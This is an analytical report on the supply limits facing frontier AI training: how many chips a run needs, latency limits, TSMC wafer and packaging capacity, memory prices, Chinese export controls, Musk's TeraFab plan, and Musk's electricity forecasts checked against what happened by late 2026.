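Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used to train Grok 4.

The calculation assumes that a developer trains on Nvidia GB200 chips with 8-bit numbers for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that no chips break down. It also assumes 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the GB200 at 2.53 times an H100. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so a GB200 can perform 5.0 × 10^15.

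One chip then contributes 5.0 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.73 × 10^22 FLOP, so the whole run would need 11.6 million chips.

| Change to the assumptions | GB200 chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 15.4 million |
| Utilisation of 50% | 9.2 million |
| 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 23 million |
| Nine months instead of 100 days | 4.3 million |

The chips in the first row are equivalent to about 29 million H100s. The largest known data centre, Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, so the run would need nearly 20 data centres that size. It would also need more than twice the roughly 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server equipment, the chips would draw 24 GW before cooling.

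Nobody could carry out the example run in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast needs less power, about 6 GW, because it assumes more efficient chips and a longer run. The number of chips depends on all of these choices, but most on the length of the run, which is also the easiest to change, up to the nine-month limit. The next section covers whether factories could supply the chips.

### The limit that more chips cannot remove

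The example assumes that 11.6 million chips do 11.6 million times the work of one, but they can't quite do that because they have to keep exchanging results. A large network doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many, and each layer must wait for the output of the layer before. Developers also divide the training text among groups of chips. After each batch, the groups have to combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next one.

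Adding chips can reduce the time arithmetic takes in each step, but it can't reduce latency, the time a message takes to get from one chip to another. It also increases the number of messages to coordinate.

Chinchilla used 20 tokens of text for each parameter. At that ratio, and if the network uses every parameter for every token, a rough calculation gives about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. With 100 million tokens in each batch, the run needs 8.2 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves just over one second for each update, during which the data has to pass through every layer forwards and then backwards.

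A training run 100 times larger would use ten times as many tokens. With the same batch size and the same 100 days, each update would have to finish in about a tenth of a second, and the network would probably have more layers to compute in that time. At some size, sending messages between chips alone takes longer than the time available for each update, so adding more chips can't finish the run on schedule.

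Epoch AI estimates that in training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, moving data starts to take so much time that utilisation falls, and that at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, latency makes a run impractical however many chips the developer has. Its forecast to 2030 puts the second limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. These estimates are for the equipment and training methods of 2024.

The run in the example is ten times above the first threshold, so 40% utilisation is optimistic for it. At 20%, it would need 23 million chips. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach the first threshold in late 2027, soon enough to affect plans companies are making now, and the second in early 2032.

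The most obvious way to ease the latency limit is to use larger batches, which means fewer updates. This works up to the critical batch size. Beyond that, each additional token in the batch improves the model less, and the developer pays for computation that adds little. Nobody knows how far the critical batch size will rise as models grow, which accounts for much of the uncertainty about the latency limit.

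Engineers can also reduce the delay itself, with faster links between chips or a layout in which messages pass through fewer switches. They can use a network with fewer but wider layers, so that data passes through fewer stages. Kaplan and colleagues found that such changes in shape raised error by only a few percent, though they tested much smaller networks. A developer could also train for longer, since nine months would allow 2.7 times as long for each update as 100 days.

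Companies may spread a training run over several data centres to find enough electricity, but messages then have to travel further. A signal takes about five milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. This delay is tolerable if the sites exchange results only once per update and each update lasts a second, but not if they must exchange results at every layer. The links must also carry enough data. Epoch AI estimates that connections of 4 to 20 petabits a second, which it considers in line with existing trends, would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. On those figures, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP across several sites would have more trouble finding the power than connecting the sites.

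## How fast AI chips and memory can be made

The example run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs the equivalent of about 29 million H100s. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 13 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. If Nvidia's total keeps growing at that rate, a company with 40% of the chips would have enough for the run in late 2027, and a company with 10% would have enough in the spring of 2029. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.8 a year, those dates would slip to late 2028 and the spring of 2031. Whether chip supply delays the largest runs before 2030 therefore depends on how fast a few factories can expand.

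### From wafer to rack

An AI processor begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines build the circuits in layers over several months, using light to print the pattern of each layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs up to about $400 million, according to *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

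A wafer has room for about 60 processors of the largest size these machines can print, and a GB200 contains two of these processors. The example run would therefore need almost 400,000 wafers, even if none were lost to defects. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024. Most of those came from production lines that could not make a leading AI chip.

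TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and only Samsung and Intel make the rest. Customers can't switch quickly between the three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a customer needs two or three years to design a product for an advanced process and another year or two to get it into full production (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

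Wei also said that a new factory takes two to three years to build. Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, puts the cost of each factory that TSMC is considering in Texas at $20 billion or more. In the meantime, TSMC can get more out of the factories it has. It is raising their productivity and converting lines from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre one. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

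AI companies could also take capacity from makers of other products, but sales figures suggest that most of their extra chips have come from growth in total production. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought TSMC an average of $17.7 billion a quarter in 2025 and about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, quarterly sales of smartphone chips also rose, from $8.8 billion to about $9.8 billion. If AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers, they could get some additional chips before the new factories open.

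TSMC also dominates the next step, advanced packaging, mostly with a method called CoWoS that sets processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring. It does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even processors from its Arizona factory have to cross the Pacific before a data centre can use them. Mint reports that TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona.

Packaging plants cost less than wafer factories, and TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Demand still exceeded capacity, partly because packages keep getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October 2026 investor call. If a plant produced the same total area of packages but switched from five times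 the printable area to nine, it would make 44% fewer packages, though each would do more work.

Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks. More companies can do this than can make wafers, and they can add production lines in months. In January, Wei reported no shortage of racks or cooling systems. By July, he described shortages of the machines that test finished chips and of power-management chips, which are made with decades-old technology. A rack worth millions of dollars can't run without cheap power-management chips, but suppliers can usually expand production faster than TSMC can open a leading-edge factory.

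### What TSMC told its investors

During the January call, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC considered the electricity supply for data centres when it planned its factories. Wei replied that he had asked the cloud companies, which buy chips from TSMC's customers, the same question. They told him that they had started working on power five or six years earlier, and that he should concentrate on TSMC's silicon because it was the bottleneck. Later in the call, Wei said that he, too, thought wafers were the bottleneck and power was "not yet" one.

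TSMC became more confident about demand as the year went on:

| Investor call in 2026 | Planned investment for the year | Expected sales growth | On data centres and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | close to 30% | Cloud companies report that they have enough power |
| July | $60–64 billion | slightly above 40% | TSMC checks building progress so that chips don't end up in storage |
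| October | $60–64 billion | about 44% | TSMC's own teams check construction and power in the US and report good results |

The cloud companies had a reason to tell Wei that silicon was the problem, because they wanted him to build more factories. Wei allowed for this in July, when he said he believed every customer's account of its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", according to the transcript in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Several companies may each be planning to win the same users, much as several developers in Britain's grid queue may be planning for the same data centre.

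TSMC also benefits when investors believe that its products are scarce. But Wei's statements about the shortage encourage customers to try Samsung and Intel, and TSMC would lose heavily if it built factories for chips that customers didn't have the electricity to run. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the investment and that a careless decision would be a disaster for the company. TSMC has since raised its investment budget to about twice what it spent in 2024. Its willingness to risk this money is better evidence of a shortage than Wei's statements.

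The October checks are the most relevant to electricity, because TSMC sent its own teams to look at the power supply of US data centres as well as asking the cloud companies about it. According to 张, TSMC told investors that the cloud companies were well prepared. But these companies are the largest buyers and secured their power early. A smaller company that began looking for a site in 2025 could have a very different experience. Amazon was also reported that month to have bought chips it couldn't turn on, which suggests that even a large company can run short of power at particular sites.

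When TSMC decides how much to build, it allows for possible shortages of electricity, packaging and memory, as well as construction delays, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США, чтобы оценить действительно ли местным ЦОД нужно*.

### When more wafers will arrive

Wei said in January that the investment of 2026 would add almost nothing to chip supply that year and a little in 2027, and that he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. In July, an analyst suggested that demand for the most advanced wafers was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap "very big", and he expected demand to remain strong until 2029 or 2030.

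Factories that TSMC began building earlier will add capacity sooner. It plans to begin production at a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year. Another factory in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that nearly 20 factory projects are under way worldwide and that capacity for the newest process, at 2 nanometres, will more than double in 2027.

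Wei also said in July that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to high volume. TSMC can copy an existing process into a new factory in two or three years. The longer period matters for a company that wants to enter the business, and it means that the processes available in 2030 are already in development.

One of those processes, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. TSMC expects it to use 25% to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre process at the same speed. If the savings applied to everything in the data centre, a site with a fixed power supply could run 33% to 43% more processors. The actual gain would be smaller because memory, networking and cooling also use power. Still, a company short of electricity has a strong reason to want the newest chips, so a power shortage can add to the shortage of advanced wafers.

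Making more wafers accounts for only part of the growth in compute. In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by somewhat more than 55% a year between 2024 and 2029, and in July Wei said growth would be stronger. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing by about 150% a year. If both rates held, computing power per dollar of TSMC's AI revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year. Better chip designs and the use of numbers with fewer bits have made such gains possible so far. If these gains slowed, TSMC would have to expand much faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

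Agents add to demand because they need many ordinary processors, called CPUs, to run software and coordinate work. CPU designers want the same advanced wafers as AI chip designers, so TSMC has to divide its output between the two kinds of chip. In June, Wei called the year's growth "insane" and said TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, asked for more wafers after Wei joked that he had none left to share.

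### The memory shortage

Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. High-bandwidth memory is a type of DRAM, and the same companies make most of the world's DRAM. Servers, personal computers and phones use ordinary DRAM, of which DDR5 is a common current type.

TrendForce, a market research firm, put the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. Output barely rose in those eleven months, even though the price climbed to about five and a half times its earlier level.

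One reason is that a memory factory, like any advanced chip factory, takes years to build. The manufacturers had also cut their investment after a glut in 2023, when prices collapsed and they lost billions of dollars. They had decided not to start factories that would have opened in 2025 or 2026.

High-bandwidth memory also requires more wafers per bit. Micron told investors in 2024 that its version took about three times as many as DDR5. If a manufacturer moved 20% of its wafers from DDR5 to high-bandwidth memory, those wafers would produce a third as many bits as before, and its total bit output would fall by 13%, even at full capacity. It would need 15% more wafers to restore its original output. Some of the expansion in memory production therefore provides better memory for AI chips but adds few bits to the total.

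High prices encourage manufacturers to build, but they also make it profitable to wait. In July, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. An 86% margin means that direct production costs took only 14% of revenue. Because there are only three large memory suppliers, each has to consider that new factories could bring back the glut of 2023.

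The price of DDR5 is an imperfect measure of how much the shortage slows AI. Phones and personal computers use memory from the same factories, and many of their buyers will put off a purchase when prices rise. Wei predicted in January that expensive memory would leave unit sales of both nearly flat. AI companies can pay more, so they may get most of the memory they want while other buyers go without. The higher price still leaves them less money for processors.

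### Which step was tightest in 2026?

Memory was by far the scarcest input judged by price alone, but prices understate the wafer shortage because TSMC chooses to charge less than it could. An analyst on TSMC's January call estimated that the average price of its wafers was rising about 20% a year, partly because customers were moving to more expensive processes. Wei said in July that raising prices four or five times would drive his customers out of business, and that he wanted them to trust the company. With prices held down, customers wait or receive fewer wafers.

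Wei's comments in July suggest that packaging was then in shorter supply than wafers. He said TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel. Customers who sent TSMC's processors to Intel for packaging could buy more wafers from TSMC, so welcoming Intel's method would make little sense if TSMC had no wafers to sell them. But the difference was probably small, since Wei described wafers as very short in the same call. He also said that TSMC's bottleneck moves between wafer production and the later steps, and that the company shifts money to wherever it lacks machines.

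Packaging is probably easier to expand than the supply of wafers or memory, which both need factories that take years to build. Wafers and memory are therefore likely to limit chip supply for longer. This fits Nieboer's judgement that chips were the bottleneck in 2026.

### China as a test

China has plenty of electricity, but the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. If electricity were the main limit on AI progress, Chinese laboratories should have an advantage. In 2024 alone, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind. Even if this new capacity ran at only a fifth of its maximum output on average, it would supply 80 GW, far more than the roughly 30 GW of AI data centres worldwide at the end of 2025.

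The US government has limited sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the list of permitted models several times. It has also restricted exports of chipmaking machines, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Chinese manufacturers have to use older machines, which makes advanced chips harder to produce and less efficient.

Huawei has shown that using more electricity can partly make up for less powerful chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading rack but used almost four times the electricity. A country with cheap and plentiful power can accept that. But the system contains 384 AI chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, so this approach doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips of any kind.

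Chinese developers say a lack of compute is their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was an obstacle for his company and that money never had been. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge to having less training compute than the leading proprietary models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put far more into research on its next generation of models.

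These developers might rather blame American rules than their own decisions. DeepSeek's statement is the most convincing because, in a technical paper, the company explains a specific weakness and proposes to fix it by using more compute for pre-training.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may provide a cleaner test. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

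Moonshot would have the same engineers, methods and Chinese power grid before and after the change, so a delay of that size would be strong evidence that it was short of chips. The delay is only a forecast for now, and Moonshot would benefit if the US government relaxed the rule. The government may also grant some licences. The crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model) could also slow Moonshot down, so if a delay does occur in 2027, it may be hard to tell how much of it came from losing chips and how much from losing those answers.

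The broader comparison between the two countries has more serious problems. One is that MiniMax and Z.ai spent so much less than OpenAI that they would have had far less compute even with no restrictions on which chips they could buy.

Chinese models are also only months behind the best American ones, less than one might expect from the difference in compute. Followers can copy published methods and learn from other companies' models, so they need less compute to reach a given level than the company that got there first. The gap between countries is therefore weak evidence of how much a chip shortage would slow the leading company.

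China's example shows that abundant electricity alone is not enough. American companies could still run short of power, because they can buy chips that Chinese companies can't and may reach the limits of the grid sooner.

### Musk's own chip factory

In March 2026 Musk announced TeraFab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. He wants it to make, package and test processors and memory in a single complex. Its eventual target is to make enough chips each year to use 1 terawatt (1,000 GW) of power, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

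One terawatt is more than 30 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Adding that much every year would take about 480 million GB200s a year, at about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Running one year's output continuously would use 8,760 TWh a year, about twice US electricity consumption.

Terafab's budget is much smaller than its target implies. Musk expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on equipment by early 2028 and probably more than $100 billion in the long run, according to Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026). TSMC invested $167 billion in the five years to 2025, on top of decades of earlier spending, and still can't meet demand that is a small fraction of a terawatt. Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*, reports that Terafab's first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion. That figure is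 less than the minimum cost of one TSMC factory in Texas.

The schedule is ambitious too. Musk told investors in October that he hoped to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the dates and said only that success by then was possible. The governor of Texas announced TeraFab's main site in August 2026, so Musk is allowing little more than two years to reach volume production. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached high volume in late 2024, using a process it already knew how to run.

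TeraFab plans to use Intel's 14A process, which would save it years of developing its own. It would still have to install the machines, train the workers and reduce the number of defective chips. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. Zhang reports that, according to a SpaceX filing, the company and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and have yet to negotiate specific projects, timetables and spending.

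TSMC might take part in TeraFab, but it and Musk disagree about who would run the factory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* quotes Wei as saying that any factory TSMC uses "has to be run by TSMC". Musk has said that his companies will run TeraFab and that TSMC could at most rent part of it. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported no agreement between them as of October.

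Musk has predicted that chip production would outgrow the electricity supply needed to run the chips, yet he is planning to spend more on making chips than most countries could afford. The two positions are compatible if he expects his own companies to solve their power problem before others do. He also wants to use some of the chips from his planned factory, TeraFab, in space, where they would not need the grid. His other reasons for building it, such as supplying Tesla's robots and depending less on Nvidia, have little to do with a general chip shortage.

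Even so, TeraFab would be a poor investment for someone who thought electricity would remain the only serious limit. The plan suggests Musk expects to have enough electricity to run more chips than TSMC and the memory companies will sell him, at least from 2028. Most of the money is still uncommitted, so the plan is weaker evidence of what he believes than TSMC's spending is of what Wei believes.

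## Elon Musk's warnings about electricity, checked against events

Elon Musk has predicted since early 2024 that AI companies will soon have more chips than they can power. He usually gives a date, which makes his warnings easier to check than most.

| Date and place | Prediction | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, Bosch conference | Companies can't find enough electricity to run all their chips | 2025 | Right at some sites, wrong for the industry |
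| April 2024, interview with Norway's wealth fund | Electricity becomes crucial to AI development | April 2026 | Partly right, but chips were still scarce |
| May 2025, CNBC | Companies start to have trouble with power generation | Middle to end of 2026 | Right, but very vague |
| January 2026, Davos | Factories make more chips than companies can turn on | "Maybe" by the end of 2026 | Some chips in storage, no sign of a general surplus |
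| February 2026, interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Space becomes the cheapest place to run AI | August 2028 to February 2029 | Not yet due |
| 29 August 2026, X | About 15 GW of chips made in 2027 can't start work that year | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1 September 2026, G20 meeting | Power for AI chips falls at least 15 GW short | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

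According to New Atlas, Musk told the Bosch conference that chips had been scarce a year earlier, that electrical transformers would run short next, and that electricity would run short in 2025. Some sites did lack power that year. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Innovation Will Bridge The Gap For USA Data Center Power* mentions two data centres in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty while they waited for a $450 million upgrade due in 2028.

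But there was no general surplus of idle chips. Nieboer saw no sign of one in 2026, and the cloud companies had told TSMC by January that silicon was their bottleneck. The estimate that AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 doesn't show whether chips sat idle, because Epoch AI calculates it from chip sales and would count a chip in a warehouse as if it were running.

Musk also said at the conference that the computing power coming online for AI was growing tenfold every six months. SemiAnalysis replied that growth had been 50–60% a quarter, or about 2.4-fold every six months, because the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory couldn't expand any faster. It agreed that AI would need a great many transformers, generators and cooling systems. But anyone who overestimates the growth of computing power by that much will predict an electricity shortage too early.

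In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund, that a lack of advanced chips was holding back the training of Grok 2, BTW Media reports. He expected electricity to become crucial within a year or two, and AI to be smarter than the smartest human by April 2026. By September 2026 he was predicting that AI would be able to do anything digital "probably by the end of next year", according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Tells G20 Leaders AI Could Add $30 Trillion Yearly*. The two standards differ a little, but his date for general AI had slipped by about 20 months.

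The CNBC forecast is hard to get wrong. Musk guessed that people would "start hitting challenges with power generation" by the middle or end of 2026, according to CNBC text reposted by Climateer Investing. In February 2025, three months before he spoke, Google had warned of a US power capacity crisis, according to the same text.

In that interview, he also promised that his company xAI would finish a one-gigawatt data centre near Memphis in six to nine months, or by late February 2026 at the latest. The data centre, Colossus 2, now belongs to SpaceX's AI business. It had a power supply of 0.4 gigawatts in January, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*, and Tom's Hardware reported satellite images that showed only 0.35 gigawatts of cooling.

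SpaceX has since told investors that its AI chips could draw 1.4 GW as of 30 June 2026, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*. Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, accounts for a little over 0.3 GW of that, so Colossus 2 probably had about 1 GW of installed chips about four months after the deadline. Few companies have built so much so quickly. But Musk was still too optimistic about the date, even though he controlled the project and was building its power plant himself.

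At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that factories would soon make "more chips than we can turn on", possibly later that year, according to Fortune. But in a 2026 article on data centres in space, SemiAnalysis judged that there was more data centre capacity and power than AI chips to use them, and that high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers would be the limit for the next few years.

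Between early 2024 and August 2026, Musk moved the date of his predicted electricity shortage from 2025 to 2027. This is a reason for caution about the next date he gives. He could still be right about the underlying problem, because companies that took the risk seriously bought generators and secured sites early, which would have postponed a shortage.

### From chips to gigawatts

Musk's estimate of how much electricity a chip needs is much more accurate than his predicted dates. In February 2026, he told Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about 1 gigawatt of generating capacity, or 3.0 kilowatts each. The figure includes networking, storage, cooling and spare generators. He also said that 110,000 chips need about 300 megawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts each.

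The parts of his estimate can be reconstructed from a rack's power rating. A full rack of 72 GB300s can require up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia documentation cited by IBTimes UK. That figure includes the rack's 36 ordinary processors. Rounding up to 150 kilowatts leaves a little power for storage and for networking outside the rack.

| Step | Calculation | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rack at full power | 150 kW ÷ 72 | 2.1 kW |
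| Add 40% for cooling on the hottest day | 2.08 × 1.4 | 2.9 kW |
| Add 20–25% so that some generators can be out of service | 2.92 × 1.2 to 1.25 | 3.5–3.6 kW |

At 3.5 kilowatts per chip, 1 GW would power about 286,000 chips, 13% fewer than Musk said. The figures probably differ because racks seldom draw their full rated power. His total would be correct if a rack peaked at about 127 kilowatts, a tenth below Nvidia's maximum. He was also speaking from memory and said "roughly".

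A separate method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power rating by 2.5 to get the power a whole site needs. This matches the report by Singh (2026), in *Explained*, that chips use about 40% of a leading AI data centre's electricity at its peak. Shilov lists 1.4 kilowatts for the chip alone, which gives 3.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site. Including spare generators would raise the figure to 4.2 kilowatts or more.

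Musk's rule therefore doesn't exaggerate how much power AI needs, and may understate it. But it applies to a company that runs its own power plant. A data centre on the public grid shares reserve capacity with other customers, so it doesn't have to buy a spare generator for every four or five it uses. Without the spare generators, the first method gives 2.9 kilowatts.

The same calculation can be applied to Musk's plans. SpaceX intends to install 200,000 GB300s a month until the end of 2026 and to continue at a similar pace in 2027, mostly with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to *По 200 000 ускорителей Nvidia GB300 каждый месяц* (2026). At 3 kilowatts each, a year's worth of GB300s would need 7.2 GW, well short of the 10 GW Musk plans to add in 2027. But Shilov lists 1.8 kilowatts for a Rubin chip, which suggests 4.5 kilowatts per chip when the whole site is counted, or 10.8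 GW for a year's supply. The plan is consistent if Nvidia delivers enough Rubin chips.

### The 15 gigawatts

Musk wrote on X on 29 August 2026 that about 15 GW of the AI compute produced in 2027 couldn't be turned on that year. The number of idle chips this implies depends on what the 15 GW includes:

| What the 15 GW includes | Power per GB300 | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with peak cooling and spare generators | 3.5 kW | 4.3 million |
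| Everything, by Musk's own rule | 3.0 kW | 5.0 million |
| Racks, plus a fifth for cooling | 2.5 kW | 6.0 million |
| Racks only | 2.1 kW | 7.2 million |

Four to six million chips is a reasonable range, though the number would be lower if many of them were Rubins, which draw more power. Five million idle GB300s would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, if each counts as about 2.5 H100s, as a GB200 does.

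Musk called the 15 GW a "consensus estimate" and did not say whose it was. *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the numbers behind it, also without a named source. Factories would make 45–50 GW of AI chips in 2027, while data centre capacity ready to run them would grow by 28–40 GW, with 33 GW as the central figure. The gap is about 15 GW near the middle of these ranges, but it could be anywhere from 5 to 22 GW.

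Almost all of the gap is in North America. North America would receive 33–35 GW of chips but have capacity for only about 20 GW, while the rest of the world would have roughly as much capacity as chips. According to the same account, the United States has enough generation but struggles to deliver power to the data centres in time, because of queues for grid connections, transformers, switchgear, transmission lines, permits and the wait for gas turbines.

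Musk's post similarly said that turning the chips on was "harder than just finding power", because companies also had to build transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, huge chillers and complex networks (24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduces the text). Three days later at the G20 meeting, he described the same figure as a shortfall of power and said "at least" 15 GW instead of "about" 15 GW. In October he named cooling and electrical equipment as the main limits on SpaceX's own expansion.

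In November Musk also warned of a cash shortage. According to Mint's *Going to be nuts! Elon Musk warns of massive AI cash crunch*, he wrote that the industry will need hundreds of billions of dollars more in working capital if it takes even a few months to get the chips it has paid for working reliably. Mint cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that the world will spend $521 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $43 billion a month. At that rate, a three-month delay would tie up about $130 billion. Spending in 2027 will probably be much higher, so Musk's figure is plausible.

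Forecasters disagree too much about 2027 for the word "consensus":

- S&P Global expects the United States and Canada to add about 20 GW of data centre capacity, up from 8 GW in 2026, according to Mint. This matches the North American figure behind Musk's estimate.
- Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report, forecast more than 50 GW of new data centres worldwide, and warn that the shortage could move to chips. They count over 24 GW at just 40 sites where construction is already well advanced.
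- The investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote him as calling this a hunch.
- The research firm TrendForce expects the gap between supply and demand to widen markedly from 2028. Until then, on-site power and existing buildings can carry the United States, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI伺服器吃電加速 集邦：2030年資料中心電力缺口達268GW*.

Gerstner's figure is 20–25 GW short of the 45–50 GW the chips would need, while the SemiAnalysis figure of 50 GW leaves no shortfall. This comparison is rough because the 50 GW may cover whole sites while the chip figure covers only racks. In that case, cooling would use a good part of the new capacity and there would still be a shortfall.

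Morgan Stanley also expects a shortage, but over a longer period. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed*, the bank estimates that US data centre developers will be 32 GW short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need, even after they use on-site generation and fuel cells. Yet it thinks the shortage is unlikely to disrupt Nvidia's 2027 forecasts, partly because Nvidia can see where its customers plan to install their chips. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* gives a larger shortfall of 49 GW in "available power access", against demand of 74 GW by 2028. Quoting the larger figure without its definition can make the shortage look about 50% bigger.

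The figures behind Musk's estimate are also hard to reconcile with other evidence about 2026. If chip production grows by 45% to reach 45–50 GW in 2027, it must have been about 33 GW in 2026. With the same regional split, North America would have received 23 or 24 GW of those chips, but S&P expects it to add 8 GW of capacity that year. About 15 GW of chips would already be idle there, and nobody has found anything close to that. Companies can put some new chips into old buildings, but probably not enough to explain the difference, so at least one of these numbers is likely to be wrong.

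### Must chip output overtake power?

According to Free Press Journal, Musk told the G20 that AI chip production was rising by 40–50% a year and available power outside China by 10–20%. He said that "obviously the faster rising thing will eventually overwhelm the slower rising thing."

The mathematics is correct if both growth rates last, but the date when demand reaches supply depends on how much of the supply AI needs at the start. If the power AI needs grows by 45% a year and the supply by 15%, the ratio of demand to supply rises by about 26% a year. Demand would then reach supply in about three years if AI needs half the supply at the start, or about ten years if it needs a tenth.

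The date therefore depends on what "available power" means. It can't mean all the electricity a country generates. Musk told Patel that the United States uses about 500 GW on average. The 30 GW of AI data centres worldwide at the end of 2025 equalled 6% of that, and at the growth rates above, AI would take about 12 years to overtake the whole US supply. Total generation outside China also isn't growing by 10–20% a year. In February Musk himself called it "more or less flat".

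A better definition, which TrendForce uses, is the power left once everyone else has what they need. TrendForce estimates that the world's grids could supply data centres with 223 GW in 2030, but that data centres would need 491 GW. It says the real shortage would be smaller, because companies can generate some of their own power.

With this definition, Musk's two statements can both be true. If a grid can supply 500 GW at the busiest hour and other customers need 470 GW, 30 GW is left for AI. If supply then grows by 1%, which is nearly flat, and other demand stays the same, the power left for AI rises to 35 GW, an increase of 17%. If other demand also grows by 1%, the amount left for AI hardly changes. So a figure like 10–20% could be right one year and far off the next.

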